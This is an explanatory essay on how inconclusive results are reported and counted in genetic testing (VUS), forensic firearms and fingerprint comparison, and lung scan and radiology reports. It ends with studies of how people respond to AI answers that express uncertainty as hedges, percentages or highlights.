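Doctors do not normally advise patients to change their care because of a VUS, but some patients may do so anyway. *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results* covers 326 women and men with cancer in one breast who could have had just the tumour removed. None had a known harmful variant. Among those with a VUS, 39.7% had both breasts removed, compared with 24.8% of those with negative results. The odds were still about twice as high for patients with a VUS after adjustment for age, cancer stage, family history and other factors.

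Other studies have found no such effect. *Rates of Variants of Uncertain Significance Among Patients With Breast Cancer* describes 103 patients with a VUS whose cancer had not spread. The 34 who knew about the VUS before surgery had similar operations to the rest, and nobody had both breasts removed as a precaution. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* suggests that differences in counselling, access to genetics experts and patients' attitudes to uncertainty may explain the mixed evidence.

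People from groups that geneticists have studied less receive more of these results. According to *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels*, people of non-European ancestry may be 1.5 to 2 times as likely to get a VUS on a cancer panel. Finding a variant in many healthy people is one way to show that it is harmless. If databases contain few people of a patient's ancestry, a harmless variant that is common among them can look rare and therefore suspicious.

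Few patients receive a revised result. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* (Makhnoon, Levin and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,715 people with a VUS in a gene linked to breast, ovarian or colorectal cancer. Laboratories reclassified a variant for 220 of them (8.1%), with rates from 5% to 20% across the four cancer centres. Of the 240 reclassified variants, 213 moved to benign or likely benign and 27 to pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

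Only 12 patients, 0.4% of those in the study, changed their care after an upgrade, but the new result mattered a great deal to them. Most began more intensive screening, and three had both breasts removed. For some other patients, the upgrade came too late to affect their care because they had already had the relevant surgery or had died.

A revised classification may also fail to reach the patient. Makhnoon and colleagues mention two people who learned of their new classifications at least three years late because the doctor who ordered the test had not passed on the laboratory's update. *Imprecision medicine (2025)*, a review of 5,158 patients' records, found 26 cases in which a laboratory had updated ClinVar but the patient never heard. ACMG says laboratories, doctors and patients share responsibility for telling patients. Andrew Stergachis, a co-author of the review, says in a Brotman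 Baty Institute article about it, also titled *Imprecision Medicine*, that this makes it "no one's responsibility".

### Should weak findings stay off the report?

Laboratories that sequence all of a patient's genes find far too many uncertain variants to list, so they already report only those that fit the patient's symptoms and have the strongest evidence. Rehm and colleagues found that 22.5% of these tests were inconclusive because of a VUS, compared with 32.6% of panel tests, even though panels cover far fewer genes. At the two laboratories that recorded grades, VUS-low made up 22% of the uncertain variants on panel reports and none of those on reports from the broader tests.

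Based on those figures, panel laboratories could cut the number of VUS they report by about a fifth if they stopped reporting VUS-low variants. In Bennett and colleagues' data, this would not have hidden any of the 300 uncertain variants that were later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Fewer patients would receive an uncertain result that they could misread, and doctors would have more time for VUS-high variants. People from under-studied groups might benefit most, because many of their harmless variants stay in VUS-low for lack of data.

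The main argument for disclosure is that undisclosed variants are harder to investigate. Of the more than 4 million variants in ClinVar, 78% were each reported by only one laboratory, so Mighton and colleagues think most have probably turned up in only one person. If that person's doctor doesn't know about the variant, nobody will test the family or look for further symptoms. Patients also can't ask a laboratory to recheck a variant they don't know about. In under-studied groups, a variant may score 0 points because nobody has examined it, so some VUS-low variants could be harmful.

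Patients may also value being kept informed. Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, interviewed 20 people whose results had changed. Most still thought the test was worthwhile, and many took the new result as a sign of continuing care, though they wanted better communication. All 20 had been successfully contacted, so patients who never heard back might be less satisfied.

I find the case for disclosure strong for VUS-high and VUS-mid in patients with symptoms, since every later upgrade to pathogenic or likely pathogenic in the American data came from those grades. The case is much weaker for VUS-low in people who were already unlikely to have a harmful variant. Follow-up is unlikely to change their care, and Mighton and colleagues think shared data and more diverse databases are probably the cheapest way to resolve such variants. That approach doesn't require the patient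 to do anything. Listing these variants in a separate section at the back of the report is a reasonable compromise when the patient's symptoms are unclear or the laboratory knows little about them.

No one has yet shown that either approach leads to better care. Bennett and colleagues tracked variants rather than patients, and Mighton and colleagues acknowledge that few laboratories have experience with reporting the grades. Until there is better evidence, a laboratory that omits VUS-low variants should keep them on file, submit them to ClinVar and contact the doctor if any are upgraded. It should also say on the report that it omits them, so that a patient with no listed variants doesn't assume that the laboratory found none.

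## Should an inconclusive result count as an error?

Forensic scientists disagree about whether an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has made an error, whereas a geneticist who reports a VUS isn't considered wrong. The answer matters in court because the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling told judges to consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The same firearms study can give an error rate below 1% or above 60%, depending on how researchers count inconclusives.

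### What examiners can conclude

When a gun fires, it leaves marks on the bullet and the cartridge case. Firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope to judge whether two items came from the same gun. They start with class marks, which all guns of a model share, and then look at individual marks, which come from tiny imperfections in one gun. Most North American examiners report their conclusions on a scale from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE).

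| Conclusion | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|
| Identification | Class marks match, and individual marks agree more closely than marks from different guns could |
| Inconclusive A | Class marks match and individual marks partly agree, but not enough for an identification |
| Inconclusive B | Class marks match, but the individual marks are too few or too unreliable to show agreement or disagreement |
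| Inconclusive C | Class marks match and individual marks disagree, but not enough for an exclusion |
| Exclusion (AFTE calls it "elimination") | Class or individual marks clearly disagree |
| Unsuitable | The item cannot be examined |

Grade A leans towards the same gun and grade C towards different guns, much as VUS-high and VUS-low lean towards harmful and harmless. Laboratories don't all use the scale the same way. Dorfman and Valliant (2022) note in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* that some ignore the three grades and some allow exclusions only when class marks differ.

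Fingerprint examiners first decide whether a print from a crime scene has enough detail to be worth comparing. If it does, they compare it with a suspect's print and report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

### Three error rates from the same answers

In real cases, nobody can check the examiner's answer against the truth. Researchers therefore run "black-box studies", in which examiners compare items whose source the researchers know. As *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) explains, the researchers record each conclusion but not how the examiner reached it.

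Suppose examiners make 1,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They report 10 false identifications, 400 inconclusives and 590 correct exclusions.

| How the inconclusives count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Left out | 10 of 600 | 1.7% |
| As errors | 410 of 1,000 | 41% |

The middle figure is the selective risk for these comparisons, and the coverage is 60%. The other two methods both reward bad behaviour. If inconclusives count as correct, an examiner can reach an error rate of zero by never answering. If they count as errors, an examiner can do better by guessing. Tossing a coin for each of the 400 doubtful comparisons would add about 200 false identifications, yet the error rate would fall from 41% to 21%. (AI benchmarks that score an abstention the same as a wrong answer have this problem too.)

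The largest firearms study produced even more inconclusives than this example. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report on 173 American examiners who made 8,640 comparisons for the FBI. The researchers deliberately chose guns and steel ammunition that make comparisons hard. These error rates follow from their counts, without the "unsuitable" items:

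| Items compared | Inconclusives as correct | Left out | As errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Bullets, same gun | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1.8% | 2.3% | 26% |

Examiners wrongly matched 0.7% of bullets from different guns and correctly excluded only 34%. A judge who hears only the first figure might assume that they correctly excluded the other 99.3%.

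The gap is smaller but still large with ordinary guns. Guyll, Madon and colleagues gave 228 examiners cartridge cases from guns that had been in circulation (*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, 2023). Examiners correctly excluded 99.1% of the pairs from different guns if inconclusives are left out of the total, but 63.5% if they are included.

The choice matters less when examiners usually give a definite answer. In a handwriting study, examiners wrongly matched 114 of 3,713 samples by different writers, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this calculation treats inconclusives as correct, and that leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. Counting them as errors would raise it to 18%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues replied (*Reply to Kukucka*, 2022) that they don't count inconclusives as correct when they calculate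 how often examiners are right. That is fair, but it helps only readers who see both the error rate and the rate of correct answers.

Fingerprint examiners make few false identifications and many more false exclusions. A 2011 study of 169 examiners by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues found rates of 0.1% and 7.5% respectively, as summarised in their 2012 paper, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. A later palm-print study of 226 examiners found 0.7% and 9.5%, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the fingerprint study included inconclusives in the total without counting them as errors, while the palm-print study left them out of the total.

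### Would the same examiner say "inconclusive" again?

If an inconclusive result depended only on the quality of the evidence, an examiner who saw the same items again should give the same answer. Ulery and colleagues tested this by sending 72 of their examiners 25 pairs of prints they had seen about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. Examiners who had reached no conclusion the first time, including those who had found a print unusable, again reached none for 91% of pairs from the same finger and 73% of pairs from different fingers.

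Most of the changes were improvements. All 47 changed answers on prints from different fingers became correct exclusions. For prints from the same finger, 33 became correct identifications and 15 false exclusions. Ulery and colleagues think much of the inconsistency comes from having to put borderline cases into fixed categories.

Firearms examiners are less consistent. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), which reports a second part of the FBI study, found that examiners repeated their own conclusion in 78.3% of same-gun comparisons and 64.5% of different-gun comparisons. Two different examiners agreed in 67.3% of same-gun comparisons and 36.5% of different-gun comparisons. These figures count a change from one grade of inconclusive to another as a disagreement.

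Dorfman and Valliant reproduce the detailed results for bullets from different guns. Of 1,165 inconclusives, 88% were inconclusive again on the second look, but only 58% received the same grade. Grade A was the least stable. Only 52 of 158 received it again, while 42 moved to grade C, which leans toward exclusion rather than identification, and 27 became exclusions. None became a false identification. Examiners repeated only 2 of the 19 false identifications.

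An official report on the study called the examiners' repeatability high because they agreed with themselves more often than chance would predict. Dorfman and Valliant object that this is a very low bar. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement rises above chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For bullets from different guns, observed agreement was 64.7% and the agreement expected by chance was 28.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.51. Dorfman and Valliant think courts should want at least 0.8.

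Combining the three grades of inconclusive raises average agreement to 82.5%, but it also raises expected agreement to 77.0%, so the kappa calculated from these averages is only 0.24. An examiner who calls nearly everything inconclusive will agree with themselves most of the time, whatever the bullets look like.

### Can "inconclusive" be the wrong answer?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive result can be an error. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) summarises their proposal and the replies to it. Dror and Scurich would have a panel of experts, or the majority of a study's participants, decide whether the items contain enough information for a definite conclusion. An examiner who reports "inconclusive" would be wrong if there is enough information and correct if there isn't.

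Counting inconclusive results as errors would stop examiners from keeping their error rates low by avoiding hard comparisons. *The Neglected Error* (2024) describes one form of the problem. If an examiner wrongly thinks that two items came from different guns but reports "inconclusive" instead of an exclusion, the mistake never appears in the rate of false exclusions.

Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied in 2021 that Dror and Scurich confuse a fact about the world with what someone knows about it. Two bullets either came from the same gun or did not, so "inconclusive" doesn't correspond to any third possibility. Under Dror and Scurich's proposal, an examiner could correctly identify the gun and still be scored as wrong because a panel thought the marks were insufficient. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler similarly argued that an inconclusive finding means only that the evidence is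 insufficient, so it is neither correct nor incorrect.

A panel can also be wrong. Monson and colleagues describe 45 cases in the palm-print study in which one examiner reported an identification and the consensus was exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them. Examiners also often disagree about what counts as enough information. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* notes that at least one examiner reported "inconclusive" for 117 of that study's 126 pairs from different sources.

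Other critics accept that an inconclusive isn't an error but distrust error rates that leave out inconclusives. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes an examiner as setting two thresholds on a scale of similarity, one for identification and one for exclusion, and calling everything between them inconclusive. Moving the thresholds further apart lowers the error rate even if the examiner is no better at distinguishing guns. *A call for open science in forensics* raises this objection to the FBI study, in which well over 40% of answers were inconclusive.

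Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, examined the problem across several firearms studies. Besides the three methods above, they considered counting inconclusives as exclusions, since neither links a suspect's gun to the crime. They also distinguished between how often examiners attribute bullets from different guns to the same gun and how often an identification is wrong. These rates are easy to confuse, but the second is closer to what a jury wants to know.

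The second rate depends on what share of the comparisons involve bullets from different guns. In the FBI study, 20 of 1,096 bullet identifications were false, or 1.8%. If the study had included ten times as many comparisons of bullets from different guns, and examiners had performed just as well, about 16% of the identifications would have been false. Nobody knows this share in real casework, so a court can't simply apply a study's rate to a case.

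Monson and colleagues defend inconclusives as a check against bad identifications, because an examiner who is unsure doesn't have to guess. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) also defend them in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, using an argument from decision theory similar to the one behind Chow's rule for classifiers.

### Following the method and telling guns apart

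Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology think the dispute mixes up two questions. Method conformance is whether the examiner followed the procedure, and method performance is how well the procedure distinguishes items that share a source from items that don't. In their view, an inconclusive result can be appropriate or inappropriate depending on whether the examiner followed the procedure, but it is neither correct nor incorrect when measuring the method's performance.

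Suppose a fingerprint method requires 12 matching features for an identification. An examiner who finds 10 should report "inconclusive", even if the prints came from the same finger. An examiner who finds 14 and reports "inconclusive" breaks the method's rules.

Swofford and colleagues recommend measuring a method's performance by publishing how often it reaches each conclusion for each kind of comparison. They invent two methods that a court could not tell apart from error rates alone, because each makes false identifications and false exclusions 1% of the time. One gives an inconclusive for 10% of comparisons from the same source and 40% from different sources, and the other does the reverse. An inconclusive from the first method therefore makes a common source less likely, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, while one from the second makes it more likely, with a ratio of 4.

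The same calculation for the FBI study measures how informative its inconclusive results are. A ratio above 1 favours the same gun, and a ratio below 1 favours different guns.

| Conclusion | Bullets from the same gun | Bullets from different guns | Likelihood ratio, bullets | Likelihood ratio, cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | 109 | 81 |
| Inconclusive A | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 | 2.0 |
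| Inconclusive B | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Inconclusive C | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Exclusion | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

For bullets, grade C is almost as strong evidence of different guns as an exclusion. Grade A is supposed to favour the same gun, but it does so only slightly for cartridge cases and is close to worthless as evidence either way for bullets. Grade B should be neutral by definition, yet it favours different guns in both columns. These ratios come from unusually difficult items, so they may not apply to an ordinary case.

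In Guyll and colleagues' study, an inconclusive result also raised the odds that different guns were used, by about 3-fold for a Beretta pistol and 56-fold for a HiPoint, which leaves more marks to compare. Guyll and colleagues conclude that prosecutors should tell the defence about inconclusive results, since they can support a defendant's innocence. I think this is the dispute's most important practical consequence. A laboratory that reports only "inconclusive", without a grade or any figures, withholds evidence that could help an innocent person.

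The test of conformance is harder to apply to firearms because it needs explicit criteria, and the AFTE scale doesn't define how much agreement is sufficient. Laboratory policies also differ. About 7% of the examiners in the FBI study worked under rules that forbade exclusions based on individual marks. For them, "inconclusive" was the appropriate answer even when those marks clearly disagreed, while examiners without such rules should have reported an exclusion.

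In 2025, Amanda Luby and Joseph Kadane proposed using the pattern of answers in a study to estimate how many inconclusives are due to the examiners and how many to the items. They count only the examiners' share towards a "failure rate". This distinction matters because copies of the same test can differ in difficulty. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two sets of a proficiency test made with the same guns. Only one set had marks clear enough for definite conclusions, so an examiner's score could depend on which set they received.

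In a 2026 reply, *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann welcomes the closer look at individual examiners and items but doubts that a "failure rate" avoids the old problem. If a single inconclusive can't be an error, it is unclear how a share of them can be potential errors. Biedermann would rather drop the three categories and have examiners report the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale.

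The disputed figures still appear in court filings. *Amicus Curiae Brief 1* (2025), submitted by outsiders in an Iowa appeal, cites both Dror and Scurich's paper and the FBI study.

### How medicine counts inconclusive scans

Medical researchers face the same choice when a scan is inconclusive. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend a 3-by-2 table, which shows positive, inconclusive and negative results separately for people with and without the disease. Blick and colleagues' bladder cancer results, described earlier, form such a table. This format gives the same information that Swofford and colleagues want from forensic studies.

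Pavlou and colleagues recommend that medical studies calculate accuracy with a rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error. The result is a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. In the bladder cancer study, the rule lowers sensitivity from 94% to 88% and specificity from 100% to 83%.

Schuetz and colleagues tested the effect of this rule on 26 studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries. Calcium deposits can make parts of the scan unreadable, so many of the inconclusive results are nondiagnostic. The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a test ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. According to Pavlou and colleagues, this was 0.93 under the intention-to-diagnose rule and 0.96 to 0.99 under other approaches, such as leaving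 out unreadable results.

The difference can be much larger in patients whose arteries are hard to image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* covers candidates for a replacement heart valve, in whom 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. Including them also lowered the share of positive results that were right from 56% to 27%, while the share of negative results that were right stayed at 95%. This suggests that the researchers counted unreadable vessels as diseased, since that would leave the negative results unchanged.

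Another study of valve patients, *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography*, did count unreadable segments as possible disease. At least one segment was unreadable in 84 of 100 patients. The scan missed nobody with narrowed arteries, so a doctor could trust a clear result, but it cleared only about 8 of the 70 patients whose arteries were not narrowed.

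Stahlmann and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues showing that the intention-to-diagnose rule can substantially bias estimates of accuracy. One reason is that the rule counts every unreadable scan as a mistake, whether or not the patient has the disease. A doctor who sends every patient with an unreadable scan for further tests will inconvenience some healthy people but won't miss anyone with the disease. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed Schuetz and colleagues' 26 studies with a statistical model that allows for unreadable scans. The model's estimates were close to those from leaving the scans out.

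Biedermann warns against copying medical methods too closely. A manufacturer can test a diagnostic kit under nearly the conditions in which doctors will use it, but crime-scene evidence varies widely in quality, and each examiner is in effect a different instrument.

A hospital can count inconclusive scans according to what happens to the patients, as in the bladder cancer example, but an inconclusive bullet comparison has no standard next step. Detectives may drop the lead or look for other evidence, and prosecutors may go ahead without a match. No single way of counting fits all these outcomes, so forensic studies should publish the full table.

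## Do people act on uncertain reports as their authors intend?

Often they don't, partly because writers and readers attach different meanings to the same words. Doctors ran into this problem with the lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The scan shows which parts of the lungs get air and which get blood, and a part that gets air but no blood suggests a clot. For about four decades, specialists reported the result as a probability in words, such as "low probability".

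### "Low probability" of a clot

The main evidence on what these words meant comes from PIOPED, a study at six American centres. *Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990) reports that 931 patients had the scan. Of these, 755 also had an angiogram (an X-ray of the lung arteries with dye in them), which showed a clot in 251 (33%). The table also includes figures from a summary in NEJM Clinician and from BestBETs' *Combining clinical probability and ventilation-perfusion scan for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*.

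| Scan report | Share of patients with a clot | Clots, out of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | 88% | 102 |
| Intermediate probability | 33% | 105 |
| Low probability | 12% | 39 |
| Normal or nearly normal | 4% | 5 |

Patients with an "intermediate probability" scan were as likely to have a clot as the whole group that had angiograms. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, which makes the result strictly indeterminate in Simel and colleagues' sense. The scan had added no information, though the result's name sounds like a finding. The result was also common, occurring in 322 of the 755 angiogram patients (43%). A "low probability" report still left a 12% risk of a clot, six times the limit for "probably benign" on a mammogram. *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, a review of imaging methods, says the scan could neither establish nor exclude a clot in two thirds of PIOPED's patients.

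Doctors may read "low probability" on a lung scan report as "no clot". Gray, McKillop and Bessent (1993), in *Lung scan reports*, surveyed 194 Scottish consultants. About 65% took "low probability" to mean an uncertain diagnosis, which is a fair reading of a 12% risk. But on a question about how they would manage the patient after such a report, only 37% were uncertain about the diagnosis. If most of the others assumed there was no clot, they would have been wrong for about one patient in eight. Many consultants also made the opposite mistake with normal scans, since only 34% understood that a normal scan makes a clot highly unlikely.

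Hospital records show what doctors do as well as what they say. *Referral Patterns and Diagnostic Yield of Lung Scintigraphy* covers 1,008 scans. Fewer than 1% of patients with a normal scan had a CT scan of the lung arteries in the next two weeks, compared with 21.5% of those with an intermediate one. The rate after a "low probability" scan was significantly lower than after an intermediate one, so doctors did distinguish between the two. Still, nearly four in five patients with an intermediate result did not get the CT. Some may have had other tests or been unable to have a CT, but a report that names no next step makes it easy to do nothing. (Naming one is no guarantee, as the many missed follow-ups after "probably benign" mammograms show.)

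### Fewer categories

In March 2009, one hospital replaced the probability terms in its reports with three plain answers: no embolism, embolism present, and nondiagnostic. *Successful and safe implementation of a trinary interpretation and reporting strategy* (2011) compares the six months before the change with the six months after.

| | Old categories (778 scans) | New categories (664 scans) |
|---|---|---|
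| "High probability" or "embolism present" | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| "Intermediate probability" or "nondiagnostic" | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| "Low", "very low" or "normal", or "no embolism" | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| Clots within three months in the row above | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The difference in missed clots could easily be due to chance, so doctors got a clearer answer with little apparent loss of safety. But the share of positive reports rose by more than two thirds, and counting missed clots can't show whether the additional patients had an embolism or took blood thinners unnecessarily.

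Before the change, 1.5% of this hospital's "low probability" patients had a clot in the next three months, compared with 12% in PIOPED. The figures aren't directly comparable, because PIOPED used angiograms to look for clots, while the hospital counted only those discovered later. But the hospital's patients also seem to have been at much lower risk, which made it reasonable to replace "low probability" with "no embolism" there. The same change would have been dangerous for PIOPED's patients.

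Other specialists simplified the scale in the opposite direction. *Impact of COVID-19 on Ventilation-Perfusion (V/Q) Scans* describes later criteria that combine "low" and "intermediate" into one "non-diagnostic" category, which includes poor images as well as readable scans that neither confirm nor rule out an embolism. A doctor who moved between hospitals using the two simplified scales could see similar scans reported as "no embolism" at one and "non-diagnostic" at the other.

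### How often is "likely" right?

Radiologists also hedge in ordinary prose, and their choice of word can change the treatment. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* gives the example of a chest X-ray. The doctor may order a CT scan to check if the radiologist calls pneumonia "possible", but may start antibiotics at once if the radiologist calls it "likely".

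Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, measured how well radiologists' words for certainty match the facts. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and matching CT reports from a Boston hospital. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth, and used a language model to extract each condition and the certainty phrase attached to it.

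To compare words with outcomes, they needed to know what probability each phrase conveys. Earlier researchers had often assigned a single number to each phrase, but Wang and colleagues used a survey of radiologists to give each one a range. "May represent" covers a broad spread around 50%, while "consistent with" lies mostly between 90% and 100%. A report that says "may represent" therefore counts partly towards each of the probabilities the phrase could mean. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability *s* and the actual frequency of the condition:

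calibration error = average of |frequency of the condition when the report conveys *s* − *s*|

Suppose radiologists take "likely" to mean about a 75% chance, and one radiologist uses it for 100 patients. If CT finds the condition in only 55 of those patients, the radiologist is overconfident by about 20 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues found that radiologists were generally overconfident when they used strong terms such as "likely" and underconfident when they used weak ones such as "possibly". They were also underconfident about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to recognise on an X-ray.

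The correction swaps some phrases for others. A program calculates how much each swap would reduce the calibration error, then looks for the best set of swaps that doesn't change the radiologists' overall mix of phrases too much. Without that limit, the program might reduce the error by making the reports less informative. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, it recommended replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". The swaps reduced the error on reports that the program had not used to choose them.

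This is more useful to a radiologist than advice to lower every probability by eight points. But nobody has tested whether radiologists would accept the suggestions or could follow them while dictating. All the patients had a CT as well as an X-ray, so their X-rays were probably harder to interpret than most. The survey asked radiologists what the phrases mean, so the method matches their words to what other radiologists understand, which may differ from what the treating doctor understands.

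Readers can disagree even about which of two hedging phrases is stronger. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) had four language models rank 42 such phrases by comparing them in pairs, then asked six doctors to compare 50 of the pairs. On average, the doctors agreed with the ranking on 78% of pairs. The two radiologists each agreed on 80%, but the two general practitioners, who read such reports rather than write them, agreed on 66% and 82%.

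### Words with numbers beside them

Readers can misinterpret terms for uncertainty even when those terms have fixed definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" as 33% or less. In experiments published in 2009 and 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In the 2009 experiment, this happened even when readers could consult the official definitions. Their answers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. The 2014 study found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

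Writers and readers may therefore make errors that partly cancel out. When radiologists write "likely", the true frequency tends to be closer to 50% than the word implies, and Budescu's readers interpreted such words as closer to 50% than intended. If doctors read X-ray reports the way the public reads about the climate, which they may not, correcting only the radiologists' words would leave the doctors too doubtful. A number beside the word would address the readers' error, provided the number is right.

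### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis at US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a 55 to 80% chance, whereas the IPCC uses the word for anything from 66% upwards. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. They may not state both in the same sentence, because a reader could easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

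A reader's next step should depend on why the estimate is uncertain. Suppose analysts put the chance of a coup at 50%. If they have good sources in the army and know that its generals are evenly divided, further reporting probably won't change the estimate much. If they have no sources, one good informant could move the estimate to 10% or 90%, so it is worth waiting for one if time allows.

"Intermediate probability" on a lung scan meant that the scan had not helped and that another test might, but a doctor could read it as a measured risk of about one in three. A chatbot that says it is "60% sure" creates the same problem, since the user can't tell whether the evidence is finely balanced or there is hardly any.

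### Early experiments with hedged AI answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For some, half of the engine's answers began with a doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but..."). The first-person version made people agree with the engine less often and answer more questions correctly. The impersonal version had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

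The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to whether the answer was right. They seem to have helped by making people more sceptical, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily make people's answers worse. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges based on this study, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

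Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied whether users can tell when a model is likely to be wrong. They recorded the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer, then showed people the answer with the model's usual explanation and asked how likely it was to be right. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the correct one only 59 to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting errors.

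In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the trials in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, they found that people judged the model's accuracy better. People's own answers did not improve, because most of them lacked relevant expertise. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like an intermediate lung scan with no further test, an accurate warning gave people reason to doubt the answer but did not give them a better one.

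### Hedges, percentages and highlights

The models in those experiments are now old, and later studies have tested more ways of expressing doubt. None of the experiments here compares all four of a hedge, a number, a category and a refusal, so comparing them means drawing on separate studies.

Hedges still reduce overreliance. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept moves that an AI system proposed on a board. When the system hedged its descriptions, they accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often, though this result was only just statistically significant. The system also seemed 27.3 points less confident. People made equally good decisions when the board was visible, and the system seemed far more confident then, so a company that judges its product by how confident it appears might drop a hedge that works.

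*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which expressing medium uncertainty increased trust. Developers therefore can't assume that expressing doubt will always make users more careful.

Percentages have a less consistent record. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty information. Others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

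- One overall percentage made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the AI.
- Percentages for each step also lowered their confidence, and they did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided.
- Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often.

None of the three displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. Some users seem to have relied on the detailed displays instead of checking, although the displays were meant to prompt them to check. We can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in their graphics and the word shading used a different measure of uncertainty. The percentages were also often poor guides, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of such models.

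Readers may also give little weight to a stated level of certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system's certainty was high, and at 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low.

Budescu's remedy of putting a number beside each word is harder to apply to language models because they can express uncertainty less accurately in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in three leading models of 2024. On science questions, for example, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.07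 with phrases and 0.18 with probabilities. A number calculated from the model's past accuracy might avoid this problem, but one that the model states about itself may mislead readers more than a vague word.

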